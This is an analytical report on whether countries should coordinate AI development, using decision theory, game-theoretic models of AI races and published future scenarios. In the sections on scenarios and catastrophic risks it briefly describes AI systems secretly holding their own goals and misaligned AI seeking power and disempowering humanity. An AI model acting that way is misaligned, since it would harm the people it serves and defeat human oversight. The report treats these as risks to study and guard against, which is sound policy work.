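# Is international coordination on AI warranted whether AI turns out well or badly?

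## The claim and what is needed to judge it

Companies in several countries are building advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and each company and government mostly decides for itself how fast to go and which precautions to take. Under international coordination, states, or firms in several states, would agree to adjust how they develop AI. They might only promise to report accidents to one another, or they might accept a limit on development that inspectors check. Advocates usually argue that no country should rush towards advanced AI alone because it may cause a catastrophe. Some go further and claim that countries should coordinate whether AI turns out well or badly. That claim is harder to defend because it has to hold even if no catastrophe happens.

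Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as able as skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developers or users intend, whether or not their intentions are good. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. A government that expects superintelligence to provide such a lead has a motive to build it first and to fear any rival that might do so, even if that expectation is mistaken.

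Researchers disagree about how near any of this is, but the pace in late 2026 makes the question pressing. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Scores of Anthropic's models on standard tests have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR credits AI itself with most of the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the most informative evidence, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic's chief rival, estimates in *Research acceleration* that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks unaided, went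 from completing 23% to 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours between March and October. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first released model with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement on the company's own scale, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Models are still much weaker at judgment. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is widening.

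### Wood's argument

David Wood states the claim most plainly in *Choose coordination not chaos* (2025). Wood, a futurist who chairs London Futurists, proposes a campaign slogan and talking points to go with it. One of them is that the need to coordinate is "independent" of whether advanced AI brings abundance or "a new dark age".

He gives six reasons just before that line. Three of them concern the possibility that AI stops improving, which he thinks would still leave plenty of danger. He adds that researchers are trying many approaches, so one of them stalling would prove little. Even if AI capable of global catastrophe is a decade or more away, effective governance may take decades to build, and he finds the record on climate change discouraging. His last reason is that humanity is also failing at other deep problems that need global coordination.

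These are good answers to somebody who wants to wait, but they don't address somebody who expects AI to be safe and useful. Wood has to persuade that reader too to justify the word "independent". His argument for such a reader comes elsewhere in the essay, where he writes that constrained systems and coordinated development would deliver the hoped-for benefits "much more reliably" than haste would. He supports this mostly by analogy with speed limits and drug safety trials, which drivers and drug companies accept and which leave people freer or better off overall. But an agreement among states, unlike a speed limit, has no state to enforce it. Wood recognizes this difficulty and proposes economic sanctions against countries that stay out or cheat. He cites nuclear proliferation and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer as cases where governance at least partly worked.

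The claim also contains a confusion that must be resolved before anyone can test it. Wood describes abundance and catastrophe as the results of steering AI wisely or badly. If so, which one happens depends partly on whether people coordinate, so it makes no sense to ask whether coordination is right "whichever happens". This report therefore uses "kind of world" to mean a set of facts that no policy can change, such as how hard advanced AI is to control. Outcomes then depend on the kind of world and on what people do in it, and the claim becomes that countries should coordinate whatever kind of world they are in.

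### Three readings

Even in that form the claim could mean at least three things.

On the dominance reading, coordination does at least as well as uncoordinated development in every kind of world, and better in some. If that were true, nobody would need to estimate the chance of disaster. This is a large part of the reading's appeal, because those estimates differ widely. It is also the easiest reading to refute, since it fails if there is even one kind of world in which countries would do better without the agreement.

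On the average reading, such worlds may exist, but coordination is still better overall when we weight each kind of world by its probability and its stakes. Two people can therefore agree about everything that would happen in each kind of world and still disagree about the policy, because they assign the worlds different probabilities.

Another reading treats coordination as insurance. A householder who buys fire insurance expects to lose money on average, but buys it because a fire would be ruinous. Coordination might likewise be worth having even if it left us somewhat worse off on average, provided that it required little sacrifice and that the agreement would avert the catastrophe or make it less likely.

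Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, in effect make a legal version of the insurance argument. They start from the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental law, that when harm could be irreversible, scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing prevention. They argue that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to guard against extinction. They do not claim that the risk is high. They write that scientists have reached no consensus on its size, and that most experts who warn of it say only that nobody can rule it out.

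Even if the legal argument is right (its proponents acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's scope), a duty to act on a risk does not settle how much a government should give up to reduce it. Precaution also applies to the remedy if the remedy could do irreversible harm, and Wood warns that societies can fail from too much central power as well as too little. The insurance argument therefore depends heavily on whether a measure is "cheap". Sharing accident reports takes little effort, but halting the most advanced research for several years might mean giving up a great deal, so someone can accept the argument for sharing reports without accepting it for a halt.

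Wood does not say which reading he intends, and his text supports more than one. The word "independent" suggests dominance. But he also writes that assuming AI will stop improving is too great a risk to take on behalf of civilisation, which sounds much more like an argument for insurance. Later sections test all three readings, since evidence that refutes one may not refute another.

### What counts as coordination

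The costs and benefits also depend on what the parties agree to do. The main forms, from weakest to strongest, are these:

1. An incident channel. Governments or firms tell one another when an AI system has done something dangerous. Each gives up some information and perhaps some pride.
2. Shared tests and standards. The parties measure their systems in the same way and agree on what a worrying result looks like, but each still decides what to do about it.
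3. Agreed limits. The parties promise not to build certain systems, or not to put AI to certain uses.
4. A verified slowdown. The parties practise pacing, which means holding the speed of capability gains to what safety work can keep up with, and they let others check that they are doing it.
5. A joint project. The parties pool their talent and computing power and build the most advanced systems together, in place of separate national or corporate efforts.

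"Stronger" here means only that each party gives up more freedom of action, so a stronger form is not necessarily better or broader. Wood's example of a first small agreement is to keep the launch of nuclear weapons out of AI's control. This agreed limit is firm, but it affects almost nothing that an AI company sells. He would begin with agreements of that size and expand them as confidence builds. He also counts encouragement as coordination, and suggests prizes, as well as public ratings that would steer customers and partners towards well-behaved developers. Parties could attach such incentives to any of the five forms.

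Coordinating on AI is different from slowing it down, and parties can do either without the other. Two governments can run a channel for reporting AI incidents while their companies develop AI at full speed, and a joint project might well move faster than the separate efforts it replaced. A company can also slow down by its own decision, as OpenAI did in the autumn of 2026. It scrapped one model release and briefly paused training of its most capable systems, then resumed after cutting off the models' internet access, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

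The distinction between slowing AI development and coordinating internationally matters because arguments for one are often used to support the other. Wood (2026), in *Removing the pressure to rush*, writes "The more haste, the more danger", and supports regulation and selective pauses. If he is right about haste, that is a reason to slow down. It is a reason to coordinate only with a further premise, such as that a developer who slows down alone will lose its place to a less careful one. Likewise, any harm from delaying useful AI counts against a slowdown but hardly at all against an incident channel.

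### What coordination is compared with

Wood calls the alternative "chaos", a word he uses broadly. His examples include arms races, products that companies rush to market without adequate safety testing, and sports in which nobody is sure which rules apply. For AI, at least three situations deserve separate treatment.

One is a deliberate race, in which developers' main aim is to beat a rival. Companies already behave somewhat like this. Bloomberg describes OpenAI and Anthropic as locked in a "heated battle" for business customers, and OpenAI released its new Astra model days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. A race between governments for a decisive strategic advantage would be more serious, because a government that lost would risk more than a company that loses customers.

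Another is a patchwork, in which every jurisdiction regulates differently. Druzin and colleagues described something close to this in 2025. The European Union had an AI Act that graded systems by risk and banned some. In the United States, the Trump administration had revoked its predecessor's executive order on AI, and California's governor had vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic harms. The Council of Europe had adopted a treaty, but its terms were very general. They found that neither the act nor the treaty dealt directly with the risk of extinction.

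The third is disorder, in which nobody directs AI development. Rules are adopted late or go unenforced, and developers have no particular strategy beyond their next release.

To show that international coordination is warranted, an advocate has to compare it with the best alternative actually on offer. Calling every alternative chaos obscures this comparison, because almost any agreement looks good beside disorder. A patchwork of national rules is a stronger alternative, since a country with sensible rules can protect its own people without waiting for others to agree, and governments with different rules can learn from each other's mistakes. Some people also defend a race, because they think the best available outcome is for the right side to win it.

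### Two games

An agreement can be good for everybody and still collapse, because each party may do better by breaking it. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models of this problem. Suppose countries A and B each either keep an agreement on AI or break it. The tables below give illustrative payoffs, with A's listed first and higher numbers being better.

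The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A breaks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the agreement, A gets 4 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. So A does better by breaking the agreement whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both break it and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it.

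In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, and either can catch a hare alone. The table differs from the one above in a single respect, which is that a country that breaks the agreement while the other keeps it now gets 2 instead of 4:

| | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A breaks** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by matching B. If *p* is the probability that B keeps the agreement, A can expect 3*p* from keeping it and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* from breaking it, so A does better by keeping it whenever *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, A can expect 3*p* from keeping the agreement and 1 + 3*p* from breaking it, so A does better by breaking it whatever *p* is.

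The two games need different remedies. In a stag hunt, it may be enough to convince each side that the other is keeping its word. In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs have to change, and with these numbers a guaranteed penalty of more than 1 for breaking the agreement would do it. Repetition can also help, because a party that cheats can expect retaliation later. That remedy looks weak if cheating brings a decisive strategic advantage, since the victim may never be able to retaliate.

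Public statements don't show which game is being played. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed with it, as The Indian Express reports. But in both tables each side gains when the other keeps the agreement, so even a company that planned to cheat would have reason to support the call publicly.

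A stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma differ in the payoff for being the only one to cheat, which here depends on whether the winner can control the AI it builds. Wood calls the rush to build the most capable AI a "suicide race". If nobody can control that AI, winning is worth little and the parties are in something like a stag hunt. If the winner can control it and gains a decisive strategic advantage, the temptation to cheat is enormous and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Governments may disagree about which of these they face. If A believes it is in a suicide race and B believes the winner will gain a decisive advantage, A will keep the agreement for as long as it trusts B, but B will break it.

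## How to test a policy when the future is unknown

Governments have to decide whether to coordinate before they know which of these games they are playing. If coordination were the better choice in either case, they would not need to know. Decision theorists call this reasoning the sure-thing principle. It is often sound, but it fails in a way that matters a good deal for AI.

### The sure-thing principle and where it fails

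The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the principle in 1954 with a story that Pearl recounts in *The Sure-Thing Principle* (2016). A businessman is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would, so he should buy it without waiting for the result. The dominance reading of Wood's claim applies the same reasoning to AI. Baccelli and Hartmann prove that two of the axioms Savage developed from the idea are each equivalent to a dominance condition.

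The philosopher Richard Jeffrey showed where this reasoning fails by changing the story. Suppose the election is for mayor, and the businessman believes that buying the property would help the Democrat, whom he expects to be a disaster for the city. The property is a good buy after the election whoever has won, but a terrible one beforehand, because the purchase might bring about the disaster.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a more everyday example. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass his exam, and also if he is going to fail. He concludes that he shouldn't study, but he has overlooked that studying makes him more likely to pass.

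The same reasoning can be applied to AI, with abundance in place of passing and catastrophe in place of failing. If AI brings abundance, coordination was unnecessary, and if it brings catastrophe, coordination failed, so countries shouldn't bother. An advocate can just as easily argue that countries should coordinate whichever comes, because an agreement would spread abundance more widely and leave them better prepared for a catastrophe. Both arguments make the student's mistake, because coordination may change which outcome occurs.

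The mistake can reverse the right answer. Titelbaum's *Decision Theory* puts numbers on another of Jeffrey's examples, in which a country is deciding whether to acquire nuclear weapons and expects its rival to copy its choice. War is worth −100 if they are armed and −50 if they are not. Peace is worth 0 with the weapons and 50 without them. Disarming is therefore 50 points better in either case. But suppose the country believes that the chance of war is 10% if it arms and 80% if it disarms. Arming is then worth −100 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.9 = −10 on average, and disarming −50 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.2 = −30, so given those beliefs it should arm. The beliefs may be wrong, but comparing the two policies under war and then under peace ignores them.

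### Columns that policy cannot change

Jeffrey restricted the principle to cases where the state of the world is independent of what the person does. Pearl thinks this excludes too much. His version allows an event to be correlated with an act, as long as performing the act has no effect on the event's probability. The difference could matter for AI agreements. If governments sign them mainly after frightening accidents, agreements will tend to coincide with dangerous AI. That correlation wouldn't be a reason against signing one, because the agreement didn't make the AI dangerous.

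The columns of the table should therefore be kinds of world, in the sense already defined. Three facts seem to matter most: how hard advanced AI is to control, how fast it improves, and how much the leader gains. Each needs careful wording, because policy can change the looser version. The actual speed of progress depends on how much companies spend and whether anybody restrains them, so "how fast it improves" has to mean how much improvement a given amount of computing power and research will produce. Similarly, "hard to control" has to mean that controlling AI takes a lot of work, whether or not anyone has done it, and "how much the leader gains" has to mean what a lead of a given size would let its holder do.

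Coordination can still affect the chance of catastrophe within each kind of world. The philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a formula that handles this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. In slightly simplified notation, the expected utility of an act *A* is

*EU*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*K*) × ( Σ *P*(*C*, given *K* and *A*) × *U*(*C*, *K*, *A*) )

Here *K* stands for the facts that the act cannot influence, and *C* for whatever it can influence, such as whether there is a catastrophe. The outer sum runs over *K* and the inner sum over *C*. *P* is probability and *U* is the value of the result. In practice, one calculates a policy's average value in each kind of world, then averages those results, weighted by the probabilities of the worlds. These probabilities are the same for every policy, a condition that the student's reasoning did not meet.

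### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and none of them is an estimate of anything. A future without an AI catastrophe is worth 100 points, and a future with one is worth nothing. If AI is hard to control, racing ends in catastrophe 40% of the time. If it is easy to control, racing ends in catastrophe 2% of the time. Countries can race, or they can choose one of two agreements:

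- Costly coordination halves the risk in both worlds but gives up 10% of the value of a safe future, perhaps because useful technology arrives later.
- Cheap coordination cuts the risk by a quarter and gives up 1%.

Under costly coordination in the hard world, for instance, the chance of catastrophe is 20% and a safe future is worth 90, so the policy's expected value is 0.8 × 90 = 72. The other entries are calculated the same way.

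| | AI is hard to control | AI is easy to control |
|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 60 | 98 |
| **Costly coordination** | 72 | 89.1 |
| **Cheap coordination** | 69.3 | 97.5 |

Racing is the best option if AI is easy to control and the worst if AI is hard to control, so it doesn't dominate either agreement, and neither agreement dominates it. The choice therefore depends on *p*, the probability that AI is hard to control.

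Compared with racing, costly coordination gains 12 points in the hard world and loses 8.9 in the easy one. If *p* is the probability of a hard world, the two policies are equally good when 12*p* = 8.9(1 − *p*), so the break-even probability is 8.9 ÷ 20.9, or about 43%. Cheap coordination gains 9.3 points in the hard world and loses only about 0.5 in the easy one, so it breaks even with racing at about 5%. Costly coordination beats cheap coordination only when *p* is above about 76%. Someone who thinks the chance of a hard world is 10% and someone who thinks it is 70% should therefore both choose cheap coordination, if they accept the rest of the table.

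This agreement does not dominate racing, because it does worse in the easy world. The danger there is so small that the agreement removes only half a percentage point of risk. To beat racing in that world, an agreement that does no more than this must give up less than about half a percent of the value of the future, and this one gives up 1%. It would dominate if it gave up 0.4%, so dominance is possible but requires an agreement that gives up very little.

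The break-even figures also change with the assumptions. If a catastrophe is scored at −100 points, as far below zero as a safe future is above it, costly coordination breaks even at about 20% instead of 43%. The table's figures also depend on the assumptions that countries keep the agreement and that coordination never adds a danger of its own. Estimating how much riskier racing is, and how much is lost to delay, requires evidence from outside the table.

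### Choosing without a probability

Many people doubt that anyone can sensibly estimate *p*. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, discuss what planners call deep uncertainty, which includes cases where we can list the possibilities but can't rank them by likelihood. Several decision rules are meant to work without probabilities, and minimax regret is probably the best known for policy questions.

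A policy's regret in a given world is the gap between the best result available there and the policy's own result. The rule selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In the example, racing has a largest regret of 12, in the hard world, where it scores 60 and costly coordination scores 72. Costly coordination has a largest regret of 8.9, in the easy world. Cheap coordination has a largest regret of 2.7, in the hard world, so the rule selects it.

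Minimax regret doesn't use *p*, so its recommendation is the same for everyone. That recommendation differs from the expected-value one when *p* is below 5% or above 76%. Expected value favors racing below 5% and costly coordination above 76%. If racing and costly coordination are the only options, the two rules differ over a wider range. Minimax regret then favors costly coordination at every value of *p*, while expected value favors racing up to 43%.

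This resembles the insurance reading of Wood's claim. At *p* = 1%, cheap coordination leaves countries about 0.4 points worse off on average than racing, and someone who follows minimax regret will accept that loss to avoid being 9.3 points worse off in the hard world. The rule is less cautious than maximin, which compares only the worst result of each policy. Maximin would choose costly coordination here, because its worst result, 72, is the highest. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that join the economy to the climate, says that maximin often leads to decisions that are too conservative.

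Analysts can also use probabilities for some things and regret for others. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) tests climate policies on 100 differently built models, averaging over the uncertain numbers inside each model and applying minimax regret only between models. The example above similarly averages over the chance of catastrophe inside each world and compares regrets between worlds. This division seems reasonable for AI if experts can say something about accident rates under a stated assumption but can't agree on how likely the assumption is.

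Adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the other options minimax regret recommends. Suppose the earlier choice between racing and costly coordination also includes a crash program worth 102 points in the easy world, because its benefits arrive sooner, and 30 in the hard one. Costly coordination's regret in the easy world rises from 8.9 to 12.9. Racing's rises from 0 to 4, which leaves its largest regret at 12. Under the rule, racing now ranks above costly coordination, even though the crash program itself ranks last, with a largest regret of 42. The presence of an option that ranks last is a poor reason to give up an agreement. Adding an option doesn't change how expected value ranks the others, and anyone who relies on minimax regret should at least check which options are on the list and who put them there.

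Mogensen and Thorstad concentrate on a different approach, robust satisficing, which looks for a policy that does acceptably well across a wide range of futures. They illustrate its tools with a study by David Robalino and Robert Lempert of carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology. Robalino and Lempert built a computer model of the economy and selected 1,611 combinations of assumptions to represent the plausible futures. They compared the regret of a tax, a subsidy and a mixture of both. They also mapped which policy did better as they varied the probability that climate damage would be high and the probability that the economy would depart from textbook assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The mixture was preferable when both probabilities were moderate or large. Like a break-even figure, such a map lets people agree on where the answer changes without agreeing on the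 probabilities.

Robust satisficing has problems of its own. Its developers say that a robust policy has "small regret" over many futures, but Mogensen and Thorstad find no account of how small is small enough. They also worry that judging a policy by the share of futures in which it does well may implicitly treat the futures as equally likely, though they think this worry may be answerable.

### Keeping options open

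So far the countries in the example have had to choose only once. In reality they will probably learn more about how hard AI is to control as they build more of it. Suppose they find out which world they are in early enough to switch from racing to costly coordination if it is the hard one. Countries that start by racing then get 98 points in the easy world and 72 in the hard one. Compared with a race that nobody can leave, the ability to switch is worth 12*p* points, which is the 12-point gain from switching in the hard world multiplied by *p*, the chance of being in that world.

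At *p* = 10%, that comes to 1.2 points. Adopting costly coordination immediately at the same probability would lose 6.8 points on average. So a government that thinks a costly agreement is not worth adopting now may still have good reason to fund what it would need to make one later, such as trained inspectors, tested ways of measuring AI systems, and officials in different countries who know each other. I think Wood's point that effective governance may take decades to build supports this kind of preparation better than it supports an immediate limit.

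The option is worth less if countries might learn the truth too late. If they have only a 50% chance of learning it in time, the option is worth 6*p*. The value of learning also doesn't always favor caution, since building more capable systems is one way to find out how hard they are to control, and a long halt could delay finding out.

Mogensen and Thorstad describe a measure of flexibility that Jonathan Rosenhead and two colleagues proposed in 1972. It is the share of acceptable long-run outcomes that are still reachable after the first decision. A decision that leaves six out of ten within reach scores 0.6. Racing can score badly, for example if a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make up the trained system), because it can never recall them. An agreement can also score badly if it sets up an authority that nobody can later dismantle. The argument from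 flexibility supports reversible measures, and some forms of coordination are much more reversible than others.

A flexible policy is of little use unless someone has decided in advance what would justify changing it. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) finds that AI companies' safety policies are strong on when a company may deploy a model, but lack outside warning signs, triggers that work across different fields, and responses that companies have committed to in advance. It warns that the likely results are paralysis or improvisation once a crisis begins. An international agreement could have the same fault, but it could avoid this by stating which test results would tighten the limits, and by letting the limits lapse if no such results appear by a certain date.

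### How published scenarios divide the possibilities

Two kinds of world are enough to show the method, but a real decision needs more. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, offers five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios are built mainly on two variables: whether AI that automates research brings rapid progress or progress levels off, and whether a single dominant actor controls development or several compete.

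Only the variable about progress is nearly independent of policy. How far control of AI becomes concentrated depends partly on policy. A joint project, for example, would concentrate it on purpose. Anyone testing coordination with these scenarios should therefore treat concentration as a possible result of coordination rather than as a fixed condition.

The endings also mix fact and policy. In the Take-off scenario, AI runs most of the economy by 2030. In one ending, it continues to serve human welfare. In the other, most of the systems had their own goals all along, and humans lose control. The story is the same until then, so the endings differ in a fact that nobody in the scenario could see. In the Plateau scenario, one ending begins when a huge training run disappoints and AI becomes an everyday tool. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival publishes the weights of a comparable model,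 and hackers remove its safeguards. That disaster depends on both a fact about training and a company's decision to publish.

Plateau's timing already looks dated. Progress levels off by late 2026 in that ending, but METR found acceleration at Anthropic, although a plateau could still come later. The centre recommends using the ten endings to test policies against a range of futures, and it doesn't claim that they are equally likely. Counting how many endings favor coordination, as a measure of how likely it is to be warranted, would assume that each has a 10% probability.

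*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert beliefs into three groups. Under the "dominance doctrine", whoever builds superintelligence first gains a decisive strategic advantage. ("Dominance" here means military and economic power, not one policy dominating another.) Under the "extinction doctrine", superintelligence arrives about as fast and is just as powerful, but its makers lose control of it. Under the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over much of the work people do, but it doesn't give one country control over the rest or end civilization.

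These doctrines fit the three facts fairly well. The dominance and extinction doctrines both assume that AI improves fast, but they differ on whether anyone can control it. Under the replacement doctrine, the leader gains much less. The doctrines also correspond to the two games. A government that believes the dominance doctrine will see a prisoner's dilemma, and one that believes the extinction doctrine will see something like a stag hunt. The taxonomy covers some combinations less well, such as AI that improves slowly but is still hard to control. Amadori and colleagues say that the boundaries between the doctrines are porous and that many experts hedge between them.

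Forecasts of when this will happen vary just as much. Some believers in the dominance doctrine expected superintelligence between 2026 and 2029. Amadori and colleagues quote Amodei's prediction that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman intelligence. In 2026, people still disagreed even about how to interpret the progress already made, as the contrast between METR and Naam shows.

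A forecast of when superintelligence will arrive can't substitute for *p*. Two people may both expect it by 2029, with one confident that its makers will control it and the other sure that they won't. They agree on how long they have to prepare, but their disagreement about coordination comes from their different views on control.

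## If advanced AI is hard to control

The worked example simply assumed that racing is much more dangerous if advanced AI takes a great deal of work to control. Researchers can explain how competition adds to the danger and work out when competitors would slow down on their own. If fear of a disaster is enough to make developers careful, an agreement adds little, even when AI is very dangerous.

### How competition adds to the danger

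The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, gives a simple picture of safe development in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and its safety range extends to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. Development is safe while the frontier stays inside the range. Safety research extends the range, and risk evaluation shows how close the frontier is to the edge. Capability restraint is the ability to stop before the frontier crosses that edge.

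Carlsmith compares controlling advanced AI to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas if anything touches them. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly and a weak flashlight for finding it, but neither helps much unless they can stand still while the lamp melts the slime. In his terms, Nature sets how hard the problem is, so the difficulty depends on what kind of world we are in. How well people respond is partly up to them, and competition makes their response worse.

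A race most directly reduces the time available for safety work. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suppose that a race doubles the speed of development. A model that would have been the best available for a year is then the best for six months, so researchers have half as long to study it, or use it as a research tool, before a more capable one replaces it. By the time AI reaches any given level of capability, researchers have done about half as much safety work.

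Slowing down might delay safety research too, as defenders of racing often argue, because that research needs advanced systems to study. But the danger depends much more on how much safety work exists when AI becomes powerful enough to do great harm than on the year when that happens. A race that halves the time available also halves the safety work done, assuming safety researchers get no more done per month. If the race brought in twice as much money and staff for safety, the loss would disappear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the opposite, because competition pulls people and AI systems towards work on capabilities, though they offer no measurement of this. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic writes that researchers are unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time, and gives the competitive nature of the industry as one reason. This is a competitor's view of its own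 situation, so it carries some weight, but it isn't a measurement either.

Competition also encourages secrecy. A developer that publishes its research ideas helps its rivals, so it has reason to hide them, which leaves legislators and the public less informed. Many of the needed responses to AI are slow even without secrecy, because legislatures need time to deliberate and institutions need time to adapt. If developers also hide safety techniques, their rivals have fewer ways to make AI safe, and a bad enough accident would harm everyone.

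Developers also need to be able to stop. A test showing that the next model lies outside the safety range does little good if the developer will build it anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much of safety research consists of such tests, including tests for dangerous capabilities and audits for hidden objectives. Even methods for containing a model that may be misaligned are expected to work only up to some level of capability, so developers who rely on them must be able to stop at that level.

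A developer that is ahead can pause until its rivals catch up, which Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls "burning a lead". After that, it has to resume or be overtaken by a developer that is still taking the risk. OpenAI's pause in the autumn of 2026 shows that a leading company will stop briefly by itself, but it is weak evidence that one would stop for a year.

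### What solving alignment would leave

So far the danger has been loss of control, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks from AI, where a catastrophe kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad:

1. Takeover by misaligned AGI. AI systems with goals at odds with human values seek power and resources, and eventually disempower humanity.
2. Misuse of aligned AGI. A person or group uses obedient AGI to dominate the world for malevolent ends.
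3. Preventive war. A state attacks a rival to stop it from acquiring AGI.
4. Accumulating disruption. Rapid advances cause one disturbance after another until societies can no longer absorb them and collapse.
5. Gradual takeover by aligned AGI. Each AI system does what its users want, but competition leads people to hand over more and more decisions until they no longer control the result.

Solving alignment removes only the first of the five risks, misaligned takeover. If the five were independent and each had a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Without misaligned takeover, it would be about 19%.

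Those numbers are only an illustration, and the risks probably aren't independent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if misaligned takeover turned out to be unrealistic, misuse might be more likely, presumably because AGI that obeys its owner is more useful to a tyrant. They also accept that aligned AGI could help people deal with the other four risks. Their argument is weakest on how likely each of the five is, since they mostly describe how each could happen. For example, they give no probabilities for two plausible dangers: AI might help a military locate its enemy's nuclear submarines and missiles, which would undermine the enemy's confidence that it could retaliate, and it might shorten the time commanders have to decide.

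The five risks need different kinds of agreement. Pacing gives alignment researchers more time, but by itself it does little to stop a government from misusing AGI that works perfectly. It also doesn't reassure a state that fears domination by a rival, which needs a credible promise about what the rival will do with AGI. Four of the five risks also arise if AI is easy to control, so a race may be unsafe even then.

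### A race with a finish line

These mechanisms explain why racing is more dangerous than pacing, but not why developers who understand the danger would race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers an explanation in which every team knows exactly what it is risking.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

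A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds an AI that works and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1. *μ* measures how much capability matters relative to skimping on safety. When *μ* is small, a team can overtake more capable rivals by skimping on safety.

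Take two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose both have chosen *s*, and one considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in the rival's place is worth *s* × *e*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − *e*. Against this, the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

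*se*/*μ* = 1/2, so *s* = *μ*/(2*e*)

or at complete safety, if that formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, both teams choose *s* = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each can expect a payoff of 0.25. If both had promised complete safety and kept the promise, each would still have won half the time, and could have expected 0.5. The corner-cutting doubles nobody's chance of anything. It cancels out, and the danger remains.

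Armstrong and colleagues also solve two cases in which the teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks. With two teams, one with capability *c* chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the stronger team wins, but it has to limit its precautions to stay ahead. If the leader is ahead by *Δ* and chooses safety level *s*, the weaker team can overtake it only by choosing a level just below *s* − *Δ*. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − *Δ* to the weaker team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. These are equal at *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so the leader can choose a safety level up to that point without being overtaken. That limit falls as the lead shrinks, which makes close races the most dangerous.

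Their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| | Two teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | Enmity halved | Capability counts for more (*μ* = 4) | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody knows any capability** | 50% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| **Each knows its own** | 67% | 56% | 8% | 83% |
| **Everyone knows everyone's** | 67% | 42% | 23% | 83% |

Each of the last three columns changes one thing from the first. Lower enmity reduces the danger in every row, which supports building trust. Five teams are generally more dangerous than two, which supports merging projects. But when teams know only their own capability, with *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

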